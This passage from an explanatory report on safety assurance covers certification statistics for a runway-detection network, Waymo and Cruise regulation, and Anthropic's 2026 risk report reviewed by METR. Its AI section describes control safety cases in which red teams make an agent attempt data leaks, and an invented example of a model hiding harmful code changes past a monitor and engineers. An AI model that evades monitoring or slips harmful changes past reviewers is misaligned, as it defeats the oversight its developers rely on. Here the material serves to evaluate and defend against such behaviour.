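| Within 0.1 points | 7.3 million | 10.7 million |
| Within 0.01 points | 725 million | 1,071 million |

Reducing doubt takes relatively few extra pictures, but each extra decimal place of precision takes a hundred times as many. The doubt in the table is the chance that an unlucky sample misled the engineers, not how often the network fails, so a one-in-a-billion doubt does not meet the one-in-a-billion standard for catastrophic failures.

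Hoeffding's inequality gives a pessimistic bound when errors are rare, because it must hold for every possible error rate. If a network made no errors on 138,000 independent pictures, engineers could claim an error rate below 0.01% with a one-in-a-million chance of being wrong.

The calculation also shows why developers should not keep reusing the test set. If they compare 1,000 finished networks on the same pictures and pick the best, any of the 1,000 measurements could be misleading. To keep the total chance of a misleading measurement at one in a million, they must limit the chance for each network to one in a billion, which raises the number of pictures needed from 73,000 to 107,000. If they also adjust the networks after seeing the results, this correction no longer works.

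Balduzzi and colleagues worked out a similar bound for the average size of the errors. The calculation assumed a test set of a million pictures, which they estimated would take 46 hours to film and 20 people about six weeks to label. Daedalean had not labelled a test set for the project, so they used the error figures from the validation pictures, leaving out one runway where the errors were biased. They present the result as an illustration, and it is not evidence that the system met any limit.

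Other bounds use the structure of the network and need no separate test set, but they are still far too weak for certification. Balduzzi and colleagues cite one that guaranteed only about 5% accuracy on a standard image dataset, when the measured accuracy was 65%.

### A million frames from a few runways

All these figures hold only for independent pictures, and frames from a video are not independent. Two frames a sixth of a second apart are nearly identical, so if the network gets one wrong, it will probably get the other wrong too. Balduzzi and colleagues found that errors took about three seconds to become unrelated. At six frames a second, 18 frames count as about one independent picture, so a million frames count as about 55,000, which is too few for even the easiest claim in the table.

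The true number is probably much lower, because the three-second figure describes how errors vary around their average during one approach. If an unusual runway makes the network wrong by the same amount throughout the approach, this calculation subtracts that error as part of the average. Engineers need data from many runways to learn how the system handles new ones, and Daedalean had filmed at 14 airports.

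Results from one stage of the second network's training show how much this matters. They concern the network's estimate of where the near end of the runway lies in the picture:

| Measure | New frames from familiar approaches | Runways not used in training |
|---|---|---|
| Median error | 1.6 pixels | 17.3 pixels |
| Error exceeded in 5% of frames | 18.3 pixels | 312.5 pixels |
| Errors within the network's own stated margin (about 68% expected) | 76% | 27% |

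On new runways the network was much less accurate, and it also greatly underestimated its own errors.

A bound on the error rate can fail even when the test pictures are independent, because it applies only to the mix of conditions in the test set. In an invented example, the camera faces a low sun in 1% of test pictures. The network is wrong on 30% of those and 0.1% of the others, for an overall error rate of about 0.4%. An owner who flies home every evening might face the sun in half the pictures. That owner's error rate would be about 15%, although the network has not changed and every picture is within the approved conditions.

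Persistent errors also weaken the filter. Averaging 18 frames would shrink errors by a factor of about four if they were independent from frame to frame, but it doesn't reduce an error that lasts for all 18. Daedalean's simulations of the filter assumed independent errors, so they probably made its output look more accurate than it would be in flight.

### Noticing an unfamiliar picture

The bounds hold only for familiar conditions, so the system must recognise unfamiliar ones during flight. Daedalean designed two kinds of monitor for this. One is an ordinary program that checks the picture's brightness and sharpness, and uses a rough position from other instruments to check that the aircraft is within the permitted area.

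The other monitor uses the networks themselves. The second network is really four networks, trained on the same pictures from different random starting points. When they disagree widely or report large uncertainties, the monitor rejects the picture. Daedalean tested it on pictures without a runway that the first network had wrongly picked out. At the chosen setting, the monitor seems to have accepted 96.4% of the genuine runway pictures, and 98.6% of the pictures it accepted were genuine. (The report defines the two measures the other way round, but they change with the setting in a way that fits only this reading.)

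That is a good result for one kind of unfamiliar picture, but it is weak evidence about other kinds, such as pictures of a runway type missing from the training data. Four networks trained on the same pictures may all make the same mistake on those, as separately written programs sometimes do. The monitor also relies on the networks' estimates of their own uncertainty, which were badly wrong on new runways.

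Daedalean had not finished this monitor when it demonstrated the system to the FAA in Florida on March 31, 2021, so it flew with the monitor switched off. The aircraft made 18 approaches on two flights. The system worked well on most of them, including several to runways it had not seen in training, but it also had some problems:

- During sharp turns it lost the runway for a few seconds, because the computer on board was too slow to search every frame.
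- On two approaches to an unfamiliar airport, a parallel runway came into view first. The system never settled on the right one and gave no guidance.
- Between airports it briefly tracked a river with two bridges, which looked like the two ends of a runway.
- It slightly underestimated distance and height on one approach because the width in the database was wrong.

The system also kept giving guidance after sunset, outside its operational design domain. Daedalean counted this in its favour because the guidance was still useful. An authority might well object, because the limit on the sun's height protects nobody unless something enforces it. On the last landing, in near darkness, the system did not find the runway, although the FAA's pilots could still see it.

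Daedalean concluded that the failures were well understood, and it found a plausible cause for most of them. But 18 approaches are far too few to measure reliability. Even 18 perfect approaches would have shown, with 99% confidence, only that the system fails on fewer than about one approach in four.

Durand and colleagues argue that approval should nevertheless rest mainly on measurement. They would treat the network as a closed box, as engineers do when they qualify hardware, and estimate its probability of failure across the operational design domain. In their example, failing to detect the runway is a major failure, permitted once in 10,000 approaches. As with reactor shutdown computers, showing with 99% confidence that the network meets that limit takes about 46,000 independent tests without a failure. Durand and colleagues would reduce the number by using simulation to search for conditions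 in which failures are likely.

The comparison with hardware is only partly right, because a network's mistakes, like other software faults, recur whenever the same conditions do. If the network misreads a runway in evening light, a search through simulated conditions can find the error only if somebody included evening light in the search. Durand and colleagues acknowledge that EASA considers a probability of failure necessary but not sufficient.

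### What EASA and the FAA accept

EASA has published more detailed expectations than the FAA. The second issue of its concept paper on machine learning lists objectives for two levels of AI, one that assists a person and one that works in a team with a person. EASA plans to cover more advanced automation later. The paper is not binding, but EASA can refer to it in an individual project, much as authorities use special conditions for other novel features. In November 2025, the agency opened a consultation on its first formal proposal for AI in aviation.

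The FAA's 2024 roadmap for AI safety assurance is more general. It favours small steps, starting with less critical uses, and builds on existing rules and industry standards. It also distinguishes networks that are fixed before use, like Daedalean's, from those that keep learning in service. The FAA's report with Daedalean carries a notice that it is not FAA policy. An applicant in America therefore knows less in advance than one in Europe about what the authority will ask for, and has to settle more of it during the project, as Ontario Hydro did at Darlington.

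Both authorities have been waiting for an industry standard that would do for machine learning what DO-178C does for ordinary software. A joint committee of the standards bodies SAE and EUROCAE, with more than 500 members, is writing it under the names ARP6983 and ED-324. Balduzzi and colleagues expected it by the end of 2022. In August 2026, *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (Christensen, Stefani and colleagues) still described it as forthcoming.

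Engineers have tested how far the existing standards can accommodate neural networks. Dmitriev, Schumann and Holzapfel studied a network that recognises the signs beside airport runways. According to Christensen and colleagues, this work showed that such a system can be compatible with the existing process up to level C, the middle of DO-178C's five levels. The level C design used two dissimilar networks, so that an error in one need not cause an error in the whole system. Collins Aerospace has done its own demonstration with a component concerned with cruise altitude. These exercises show how an applicant might comply, but they are not approvals of a product in service.

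Level C is for software whose failure would be classed as major. Daedalean put wrong guidance that the system fails to flag in that class, provided a pilot is flying in daylight and can see the real runway. On an aircraft that lands itself, nobody is there to notice the error, and it could cause a crash. Christensen and colleagues consider the standard methods insufficient above level C.

### Limits around the network

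One way to use a network in a more critical role is to surround it with something simpler that engineers can certify by ordinary means. Christensen and colleagues at the German Aerospace Center examine a strict version of this, which they call a safety net, for simplified collision-avoidance systems. Engineers run the network on every entry in the original table of advice and store the entries where its answer is wrong. In flight, the computer checks these stored entries first and uses the network only if the situation is not among them.

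In the best designs, the network reproduced at least 97% of the table. For a table with a million entries, that would leave at most 30,000 exceptions to store. The network and the list of exceptions together took up almost a thousand times less space than the table for turns, and more than ten times less than the table for climbs and descents. They match the table at every point, however poor the network is, because a worse network only makes the list longer. The guarantee does not cover situations between those points, and any bad advice in the original table remains.

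This works because the table contains the right answer for every entry. No such table exists for pictures of runways, so a landing system needs a looser limit. An ordinary program could compare the network's estimate of the aircraft's position with one from satellite navigation, and withdraw the guidance if they differ too much. The aircraft can then climb away and try again, provided it has enough fuel and height.

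Such a check can greatly reduce what developers have to prove about the network, as the backup did for the computers at Sizewell B. If the network gives dangerously wrong guidance on one approach in 10,000 and the check independently misses one such error in 1,000, dangerous guidance gets through once in 10 million approaches. To support a claim that the network alone is that reliable, testers would need 46 million approaches without a failure.

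But Daedalean's system is partly intended for use when satellite navigation has failed, which makes this check unavailable. The aircraft's motion sensors can replace satellite navigation only briefly, because their errors grow with time. The remaining program can still block a steep dive or a sharp turn near the ground. A gentle, steady descent towards a taxiway would not break those rules, and the program could reject it only if it could recognise a runway itself.

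## Driverless taxis on public roads

A driverless taxi has to deal with whatever happens on the road. If engineers describe a junction by ten features, such as the weather, the traffic lights and what the nearest cyclist is doing, and allow five values for each, they already have nearly ten million situations. Each can also unfold in many ways, because other road users react to the taxi.

Testing a car on a list of scenarios therefore gives little information about how often it will crash. *TeraSim* (2025) describes a simulator that fills the roads with ordinary traffic instead of scripted events, so engineers can estimate a crash rate. In the simulator, the open-source driving software Autoware Universe crashed about once every 240 miles, some 2,000 times as often as an average human driver. The testers gave the software perfect information about its surroundings, so even this rate leaves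 out crashes caused by mistakes in recognising objects.

### No certificate to apply for

No American authority approves a car design before sale. Under a 1966 federal law, manufacturers certify that their vehicles meet federal safety standards. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) writes those standards, investigates suspected defects and can order recalls. The standards cover equipment such as brakes and airbags, but not how well a computer drives. NHTSA's guidance on automated driving is voluntary. The agency began to revise it in July 2026 and plans to take comments for a year, according to GlobalAutoRegs (2026), a site that tracks vehicle regulation. Safety cases are among the possible topics.

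States decide who may use their roads. In California, a driverless taxi company needs a permit from the Department of Motor Vehicles to operate without a driver, and one from the Public Utilities Commission to charge passengers. The federal regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, challenges companies after their cars are on the road, through compulsory crash reports, investigations and recalls. The burden of proof also shifts from the company to the agency, which must establish that a defect exists before it can force a recall.

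### Waymo's safety case

Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, runs driverless taxis in more than ten American cities. It writes a safety case to show that its system poses no "unreasonable risk", and it reviews each new combination of software and hardware before release. According to Waymo, engineers sort hazards into three layers: the design of the vehicle, its driving behaviour, and operations such as the staff who answer a car's requests for help. They set acceptance criteria and check the evidence against them. A separate analysis examines whether the method itself is adequate.

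Simulation supplies much of the evidence on driving behaviour. In one study, Waymo's researchers reconstructed fatal crashes between human drivers in Chandler, Arizona, and put the Waymo software in the place of one of the drivers:

- When it replaced the driver who had started the crash, it avoided every crash.
- When it replaced the other driver, it avoided 82%.

The first result is less impressive than it looks, because software that obeys the speed limit and stops at red lights will not cause many of the crashes that reckless drivers cause. The second result is a better test of the software's reactions.

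Waymo also compares its software with a stricter standard, a model of a human driver who is sober and always watching the danger. In a 2022 study of some of the Chandler crashes, Waymo reported that this ideal driver would have avoided 62.5% of them and its software 75%. But reconstructions include only crashes that humans had, so they cannot reveal new kinds of crashes that humans would not cause.

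Waymo has published its method and acceptance criteria, but it decides for itself whether a release meets them. Outsiders can't check the evidence for a particular release the way the Canadian regulator checked the Darlington tables.

### 271 million miles

What outsiders can check is the crash record. By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. Waymo compares its crashes with those that average human drivers would have had over the same distance:

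| Type of crash | Expected of human drivers | Waymo | Reduction | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% | 85–99% |
| Any reported injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% | 79–85% |
| Airbag inflated in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 82% | 77–85% |

The counts follow from the percentages and differences that Waymo publishes. The intervals account for chance in Waymo's count but treat the human rate as exact. Chance cannot explain results like these, so any serious objection must be about the baseline.

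Waymo takes the baseline from police reports and mileage estimates for the areas where it operates. It leaves out freeways and gives more weight to the districts where its cars drive most. For its own cars, it counts every crash in which another vehicle or person touched the car while it was moving or waiting, whoever was at fault.

Waymo has to report all of its injury crashes, while people fail to report an estimated 32% of theirs to the police, so Waymo raises the human injury rate to compensate. With this correction, human drivers would have had 1,024 injury crashes compared with Waymo's 183, a reduction of 82%. Without it, they would have had about 696, and the reduction would be 74%. Waymo still has fewer injury crashes either way, but it goes too far in announcing that "at least 841 people" avoided injuries, because 841 is the difference between 1,024 and 183, and without the correction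 it would be about 513. The 32% is also a national estimate, which may not fit these cities.

Critics have raised other objections:

- **The drivers.** The baseline includes people who are drunk, tired or looking at their phones. Waymo replies that it wants to measure its effect on today's roads, and that nobody knows how many miles sober drivers cover. This is a fair answer to the question of whether Waymo reduces injuries, but not to whether it drives as well as a competent person.
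- **The cars.** Waymo's cars are newer than most. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) cites an insurance study of 25.3 million Waymo miles that addresses this. Injury claims were 92% lower than for all human drivers, and still 90% lower than for people driving the latest cars. Waymo collaborated on the study with the reinsurer Swiss Re.
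- **The conditions.** Analysts cited by Quartz (2026) point out that the cars drive only on urban roads that Waymo has already mapped. The cities have little snow, and the baseline does not adjust for the time of day.
- **Empty cars.** A taxi on its way to a customer has nobody inside to hurt. This would lower the injury figures, but airbags inflate whether or not anyone is inside, and those crashes fell by about as much.

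The kinds of crash also fit the claim that the software drives well. Waymo had 15 injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections, compared with the 404 that human drivers would have had. It did least well in rear-end crashes, with 88 compared with 169 for human drivers. A car can do little to avoid being hit from behind, although braking unexpectedly can cause such a crash.

*Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) instead compares the mix of crash types, so it does not need mileage data, which not every company publishes. Its results agree with Waymo's about intersections and single-vehicle crashes, but they cannot show how often a company's cars crash.

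### What the miles show about deaths

In 2016 Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation, a research institute, calculated how far driverless cars would have to travel to prove themselves on deaths. American drivers were then involved in 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. By the same reasoning that testers use for reactor shutdown computers, a fleet with that death rate would have a 5% chance of driving *m* miles without a death when

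*e*^(−0.0000000109*m*) = 0.05

which gives *m* ≈ 275 million miles. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need about 12.5 years. Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not establish safety by test driving alone before they put the cars into use.

Waymo must have passed 275 million miles in July 2026, but the calculation requires that many miles without a death. At least two people have died in crashes involving a driverless Waymo. In January 2025 a speeding car in San Francisco hit a row of vehicles stopped at a light, including an empty Waymo, and killed a person in one of the others. That September a motorcyclist in Tempe, Arizona, died after running into the back of a Waymo. Neither crash suggests that the software drove badly, but human death rates also include people who were hit while waiting at a light.

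With two deaths, the distance needed rises from 275 million miles to about 578 million. At the rate RAND used, human drivers would have had about three deaths in 271 million miles, and a fleet no safer than they are would have had a 43% chance of two or fewer. The comparison is somewhat unfair to Waymo, because a crash with another car is counted against Waymo's miles alone, while the national rate spreads it over the miles of both vehicles. Even so, the data can't settle the matter, and Waymo says it has not driven far enough for a statistically significant result on deaths.

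The large fall in serious injuries is indirect evidence that Waymo also prevents deaths, since the same kinds of crashes tend to cause both. This evidence would be misleading only if the software had a rare, unusually deadly failure.

### Stopped school buses

American drivers must stop for a school bus when its red lights are flashing and its stop arm is out, because children may be crossing. In 2025 a video from Atlanta showed a Waymo going around such a bus. NHTSA opened an investigation that October. *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions liées* (St-Pierre, 2026) reports that schools in Austin recorded 19 violations and schools in Atlanta recorded six.

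Crash statistics could not have exposed this fault, because Waymo reported no collisions, according to The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query into whether Waymo's software fix stopped its*. Reuters' *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026) reports that a car could slow down or stop for a school bus at first and then drive past it.

Waymo told NHTSA that it had finished installing a software fix on November 17, 2025. On December 10 it filed a recall, which covered 3,067 vehicles according to *Waymo under NHTSA recall query for school bus* (Wilson, 2026). A recall of this kind leaves the cars on the road and puts the defect and the remedy on record, so that NHTSA can later ask whether the remedy worked.

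On November 6, 2026, NHTSA opened a "recall query" into 2,895 Waymo vehicles to find out whether the fix for school bus incidents was adequate and what caused the later incidents. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026) quotes the agency as saying that "a majority" of the incidents it had identified happened after the fix. Waymo says it has had no school bus citations since March.

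The fault clearly recurred, but having "a majority" of incidents after the fix does not show that the fix was useless. If, hypothetically, Waymo's cars had illegally passed 10 buses in 10,000 encounters before the fix and 15 in 60,000 afterwards, most of the incidents would have come after the fix even though the rate had fallen by three quarters. To judge the remedy, NHTSA needs the number of encounters as well as the number of violations, and probably only Waymo has the encounter count. The lack of citations is also weak evidence, because a car can break the law when no police officer or camera is there to record it.

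Waymo's good crash record doesn't excuse a defect that endangers children. A company can prevent hundreds of injuries at intersections and still need a recall to fix such a defect. Boeing likewise had to fix the 787's battery, however safe the rest of the aircraft was.

### Cruise and the missing part of the story

On the night of October 2, 2023, a car driven by a human hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The taxi braked but struck her and stopped. It then tried to pull over to the side of the road, dragging her underneath it for about 20 feet. She survived with serious injuries.

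The engineering firm Exponent later traced the dragging to a software error. The software had registered a side collision, for which it was programmed to pull over, and had not recognised that a person was under the car. Cruise recalled 950 cars in November to change how they responded after a collision.

By then, Cruise's failure to tell regulators about the dragging was a bigger problem than its software. When its staff met NHTSA and California's DMV on October 3, more than 100 employees already knew about the dragging. The staff played a video of the crash but did not mention that the car had moved again after stopping. The DMV said the video it saw ended at the first stop and that it learned of the dragging from another agency. Cruise also left the dragging out of written reports to NHTSA.

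The DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits on October 24, saying that the cars were unsafe and that the company had misrepresented their safety. Cruise soon stopped driverless operations across the country.

Cruise hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to investigate. The firm reported in January 2024 that Cruise had tried to show officials the whole video, but that a poor internet connection had probably prevented some of them from seeing it. Staff had decided to let the video "speak for itself". The firm did not find that staff had set out to deceive the regulators, and blamed poor leadership and an "us versus them" attitude towards regulators. In November 2024, in a federal criminal case, Cruise admitted to filing a false report to influence a federal investigation and agreed to pay $500,000.

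The other penalties against Cruise were also small for a company of its size. TechYes (2023) reported that the state might fine Cruise up to $1.5 million, but the Public Utilities Commission settled for $112,500. NHTSA imposed a separate penalty of $1.5 million. Losing the permits cost far more, because Cruise could no longer run its main business. General Motors stopped funding the taxi service in December 2024.

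Within weeks, engineers could correct how Cruise's cars responded to a collision, but the DMV had no comparable way to restore its trust in the company's evidence. After a crash, the developer holds the video, the sensor recordings and the software's record of its decisions, so an authority that cannot rely on the developer's account has little else to examine.

### Approval before use

Many countries require an authority to approve a vehicle type before anyone sells it. The United Nations forum that writes common rules for them adopted a regulation on automated driving on June 24, 2026. Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026) lists what a manufacturer would have to provide:

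1. a safety management system covering how the company finds and controls hazards
2. a safety case showing no unreasonable risk, with evidence from simulation, test tracks and public roads
3. proof that its simulators are credible
4. data recorders in the vehicles, and continuous monitoring and reports once they are in use.

The system must be at least as safe as a competent human driver. This standard is stricter than Waymo's main comparison, which uses an average that includes drunk and distracted drivers. Waymo's model of a sober, attentive driver is closer to the standard, but it describes reactions in simulated emergencies and does not provide a crash rate.

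The regulation contains few tests with fixed pass marks. A co-chair of the group that drafted it said that it relies more on the management system, the safety case and monitoring in service, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Draft Guidance and Interpretation Document for the ADS Regulations*. This is sensible because nobody can list every traffic situation. But two authorities could judge the same safety case differently, which matters because countries that apply the regulation are supposed to recognise each other's approvals. In October 2026 British officials pointed out that some requirements lacked instructions for assessing them and that some instructions did not correspond to any requirement.

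The regulation, number 185, was not yet in force in December 2026. The United Nations (2026) notified the member countries on July 30 and gave them six months to object. The regulation will take effect at the end of January 2027 unless more than a fifth of them object. A parallel text, Global Technical Regulation 26, contains similar requirements for countries such as the United States that do not approve vehicle types in advance. It would not by itself require Waymo to seek approval from NHTSA.

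Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires ministers to set safety principles under which self-driving vehicles must be at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers". A company must take legal responsibility for how each authorised vehicle drives, and a vehicle without a person in charge needs a licensed operator. The Act also makes it a crime for these companies to withhold safety information or give false safety information, which addresses the kind of conduct seen at Cruise.

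The government planned to introduce the full system in the second half of 2027. An interim permit scheme for driverless taxis and buses opened in May 2026, but *Why London's first robotaxi still has a driver in the seat* (Popa, 2026) found in September that nobody had used it. The first service in London, by the British company Wayve and Uber, operated under ordinary private hire licences, which require a human driver. In October the transport writer Christian Wolmar counted a couple of dozen test vehicles in London, all with safety drivers. In *London is the big test for driverless cars* (2026), he supported calls from the London Assembly for more local control over when the service starts.

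Countries that require proof of safety before driverless taxis can operate have little experience judging it. The United States has evidence from hundreds of millions of miles of driving, but no federal approval process in which a company could submit it.

### What a software update does to an approval

Canada's regulator let the Darlington nuclear plant run on condition that nobody changed the program. A driverless taxi company could hardly accept that condition, because it discovers faults such as the one with school buses only after its cars are in service, and it has to change the software to correct them.

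The UN's existing rules on software updates offer a compromise. The manufacturer must have an approved process for managing updates and work out whether each one affects anything the approval covers. If an update doesn't, the manufacturer can install it and keep a record. Otherwise, the manufacturer must ask the authority to extend the approval, or apply for a new one. Identification numbers link the software to the regulations under which an authority approved it.

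This works well when engineers can tell what a change affects. For example, a new map display should not alter the brakes. But if one neural network does all the driving, retraining it on school buses could also change how it treats parked lorries. Japan warned the UN group in October 2026 that such systems make it hard to see why a car made a decision, to reproduce the decision, or to find the root cause of an accident. The same month, the Netherlands proposed that authorities supervise how a company manages its data, training, testing and changes, so that they need not approve each updated model again. That would resemble design assurance for aircraft software under DO-178C, though DO-178C also requires developers to verify the finished program against its requirements.

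Software updates also weaken the statistical evidence. Waymo's 271 million miles were driven on many releases, and results from older releases may not apply to the current one. The same problem arises when a reactor's shutdown program is repaired partway through its tests. Waymo pools the releases because splitting the data would leave too few crashes to compare, and it notes that recent miles make up most of the total.

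Evidence about a new software release accumulates faster for injuries than for deaths. Waymo's cars covered nearly 4 million miles a week in the first half of 2026. Over that distance, average human drivers would have about 15 injury crashes and Waymo would normally have about 3, so a release that drove as badly as an average human would soon stand out. Showing with 95% confidence that a release causes serious injuries no more often than human drivers do would take at least three and a half weeks without a serious-injury crash. Showing the same for deaths would take more than a year, and Waymo would probably have replaced the release by then.

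Near misses can give regulators earlier warnings. The European Commission tested two near-miss measures on recordings of 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes by human drivers. The better one, distance to the vehicle in front, ranked a crash as more dangerous than a stretch of normal driving about 88% of the time. This measure can show that a new software release drives too close to other cars, but it would not detect a taxi passing a stopped school bus on an otherwise empty road.

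## An AI company's risk report before an outside reviewer

In the United States, a company can deploy a frontier model, one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time, without government approval. Some companies still explain in writing why they consider their models safe enough and let outsiders check the reasoning. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published a 186-page risk report of this kind on August 14, 2026. According to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026), the report discussed Model 2, an unreleased model more capable than Claude Mythos 5. METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that tests AI models, reviewed two parts of the report.

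### Building a safety case for an AI model

The argument in such a report is a form of safety case. *Safety Cases: How to Justify the Safety of Advanced AI Systems*, by Joshua Clymer and colleagues, proposed safety cases for advanced AI in March 2024. That October, *Safety cases for frontier AI*, by Marie Buhl and colleagues, took up the idea, drawing on industries such as aviation and nuclear power. It divides a safety case into an objective (how safe is safe enough), a scope (which model, in which setting), arguments and evidence.

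*A sketch of an AI control safety case* (Korbak et al., 2025) describes a hypothetical company that lets an AI agent work on its internal systems. The company cannot rule out that the agent will try to leak data, so it relies on safeguards such as monitoring. To test them, a red team plays the attacker and makes the agent attempt leaks in a simulation of the real workplace. The company must then defend three claims: that the red team drew out the agent's full ability to leak data, that the safeguards work at least as well in real use as in the test, and that the company's estimate of the risk in real use is cautious.

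A smaller invented case shows how the parts fit together. A model writes code for a company, and an automated monitor and then an engineer check each change:

| Part | Content |
|---|---|
| Claim | At most 1 in 200 harmful changes would get past both checks |
| Argument | The monitor misses 3% and engineers miss 10%, and 0.03 × 0.10 = 0.003, or 3 in 1,000 |
| Evidence | Testers had the model hide 1,000 harmful changes in ordinary code and tried each check separately |
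| Objection | A change subtle enough to fool the monitor may fool the engineer too |
| Answer | Testers pass the 30 changes that the monitor missed to engineers, who miss 12 of them |

Twelve in 1,000 is more than twice what the claim allows, so the company has to add another check or make a weaker claim. A short test was enough to settle this objection, which is the familiar one about common causes. It is much harder to answer the objection that the model may be able to write subtler harmful changes than the ones it wrote for the testers.

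### What Anthropic claimed

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) makes eight numbered claims about misalignment, in which a model acts on aims its developer did not intend. The company thinks its models are unlikely to be concealing strong abilities. It expects the misalignment it knows about to cause little harm, and thinks monitoring and other safeguards would probably prevent most catastrophes that unknown misalignment could cause. It also claims to have considered the right threats.

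Anthropic's third claim is that its models are "very unlikely" to have severe, pervasive misalignment that it doesn't yet know about. It gives four grounds: its experience with earlier models, its experiments with deliberately bad training, the way it trained these models, and its tests of their behaviour. Anthropic judges that each ground alone shows only that such misalignment is "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely". Together they can support "very unlikely" only if they are at least partly independent, as with the branches of a fault tree.

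Anthropic raised its rating of this risk from very low to low. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), from the security blog ai.rud.is, adds that the company also changed a rating for chemical and biological weapons after disclosing a previously overlooked eleven-month gap in a classifier. Anthropic kept its rating for automated research at low, but with less confidence, because models were already scoring near the maximum on the best tests. Those tests could no longer show how much better the next model was.

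The danger of automated research is that AI speeds up the development of more capable AI. According to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026), Anthropic reported that Claude wrote a "large majority" of the code merged into its products and that AI made its research significantly faster, though not yet twice as fast.

The factor of two mattered because Anthropic's safety policy uses it as an early-warning threshold. According to the summary in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026), the company meets the threshold if it observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research, and if the automation of research is a plausible cause.

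### Public wording and private doubts

METR had criticised this part of Anthropic's argument before. The previous report, from February 2026, relied on a survey of how staff used the model. METR (2026) found the survey too small and its questions too coarse, and cited its own research on how badly people estimate such things. It also noticed that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no". METR agreed that the risk was very low, but only because of evidence outside the report, such as its own tests. It would probably have disagreed if it had judged the risk from the report alone.

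In August METR could compare the public report with a private version, and *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes how they differed. In the public version, Anthropic wrote that AI was speeding up research "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, its central estimate was just below two, and it thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the private indicators. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

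Anthropic's public wording was not false, because it matched the company's central estimate. But it left out the uncertainty, which readers most needed to know because the threshold was exactly two. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the mid-July models posed a low risk of catastrophe and finds it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. The omission was less serious than Cruise's silence about the dragged pedestrian, because Anthropic had given its reviewer the missing passage.

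### Eleven weeks of measurements

METR also made its own estimate of the speed-up. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic from August 12 to October 29, 2026. They interviewed about 15 employees and studied benchmark scores, computing power, staff numbers and the use of AI. They did not try the unreleased models, and had not asked to.

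The main measure was an index that combines each model's benchmark scores into one number. METR's main result was that the index rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that an earlier estimate was about 1.7. METR dated each model from the day when most employees could use it, so that it could include models the public never saw. This matters because, as Mowshowitz also notes, with public models alone one could still argue for a single jump followed by the old pace.

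| Analysis | Rate of progress compared with March 2024 to October 2025 |
|---|---|
| Main estimate | 1.9 times (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Range across other ways of analysing the data | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Including models from all developers | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgement | About 2 times, though 1.3 or 3 would not surprise it |

METR suggests that the figure in the third row may be lower because the index understated Anthropic's earlier models, or because Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do. All the figures concern well-specified tasks, and it is uncertain how far they apply to messier work. The data are also too imprecise to establish whether progress had doubled, since the interval runs from well below two to well above it.

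METR attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI. On the main estimate, progress sped up by 0.9 times the old rate. AI would then account for 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72 of that 0.9, and without AI, progress would have been about 1.2 times the old rate. METR was confident that faster growth in computing power was not the cause. The 80% figure is much less certain, and Anthropic redacted METR's reasons for it.

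Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment, calculated how much faster researchers would have to work to double progress. A simplified version goes like this:

1. Suppose that better algorithms and greater computing power used to contribute one unit of progress a year each.
2. To double the total from two units to four, while computing power still contributes one, algorithms have to contribute three.
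3. Research on algorithms needs both labour and experiments. If they matter equally, and computing power for experiments grows no faster than before, tripling the output takes 3² = 9 times the labour.

Cotra gives a range of four to nine times, and guesses about ten once the easier ideas have run out. Anthropic's staff informally put their speed-up at about 12 times. Cotra finds the match surprisingly good. It is weak confirmation, though, because METR had criticised using staff surveys to answer this kind of question, and because the model assumes equal weights.

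### What the public could not see

In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic's stated aim was to protect "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR could still list the kinds of evidence it had to leave out, which included estimates of algorithmic progress, forecasts, and details of what might slow research down. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) highlights METR's finding that no obvious bottleneck would prevent further acceleration over the next year, but readers have to take that finding on trust.

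Anthropic's reason is plausible, since describing what speeds up research could help a competitor speed up its own. But a company would also have commercial reasons to hide such details, and outsiders cannot tell which reason applied to which passage. In a 2025 pilot, Anthropic gave METR all the redacted text and asked it to comment on whether the redactions were appropriate (Anthropic, 2025). Publishing a reviewer's verdict on each redaction would give readers more to rely on than the company's word.

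The terms have varied from one review to the next. METR (2026) evaluated Claude Mythos 5.1 before its release, and Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, examined the eight claims about misalignment:

| METR's work in 2026 | What it could examine | Anthropic's control over the text |
|---|---|---|
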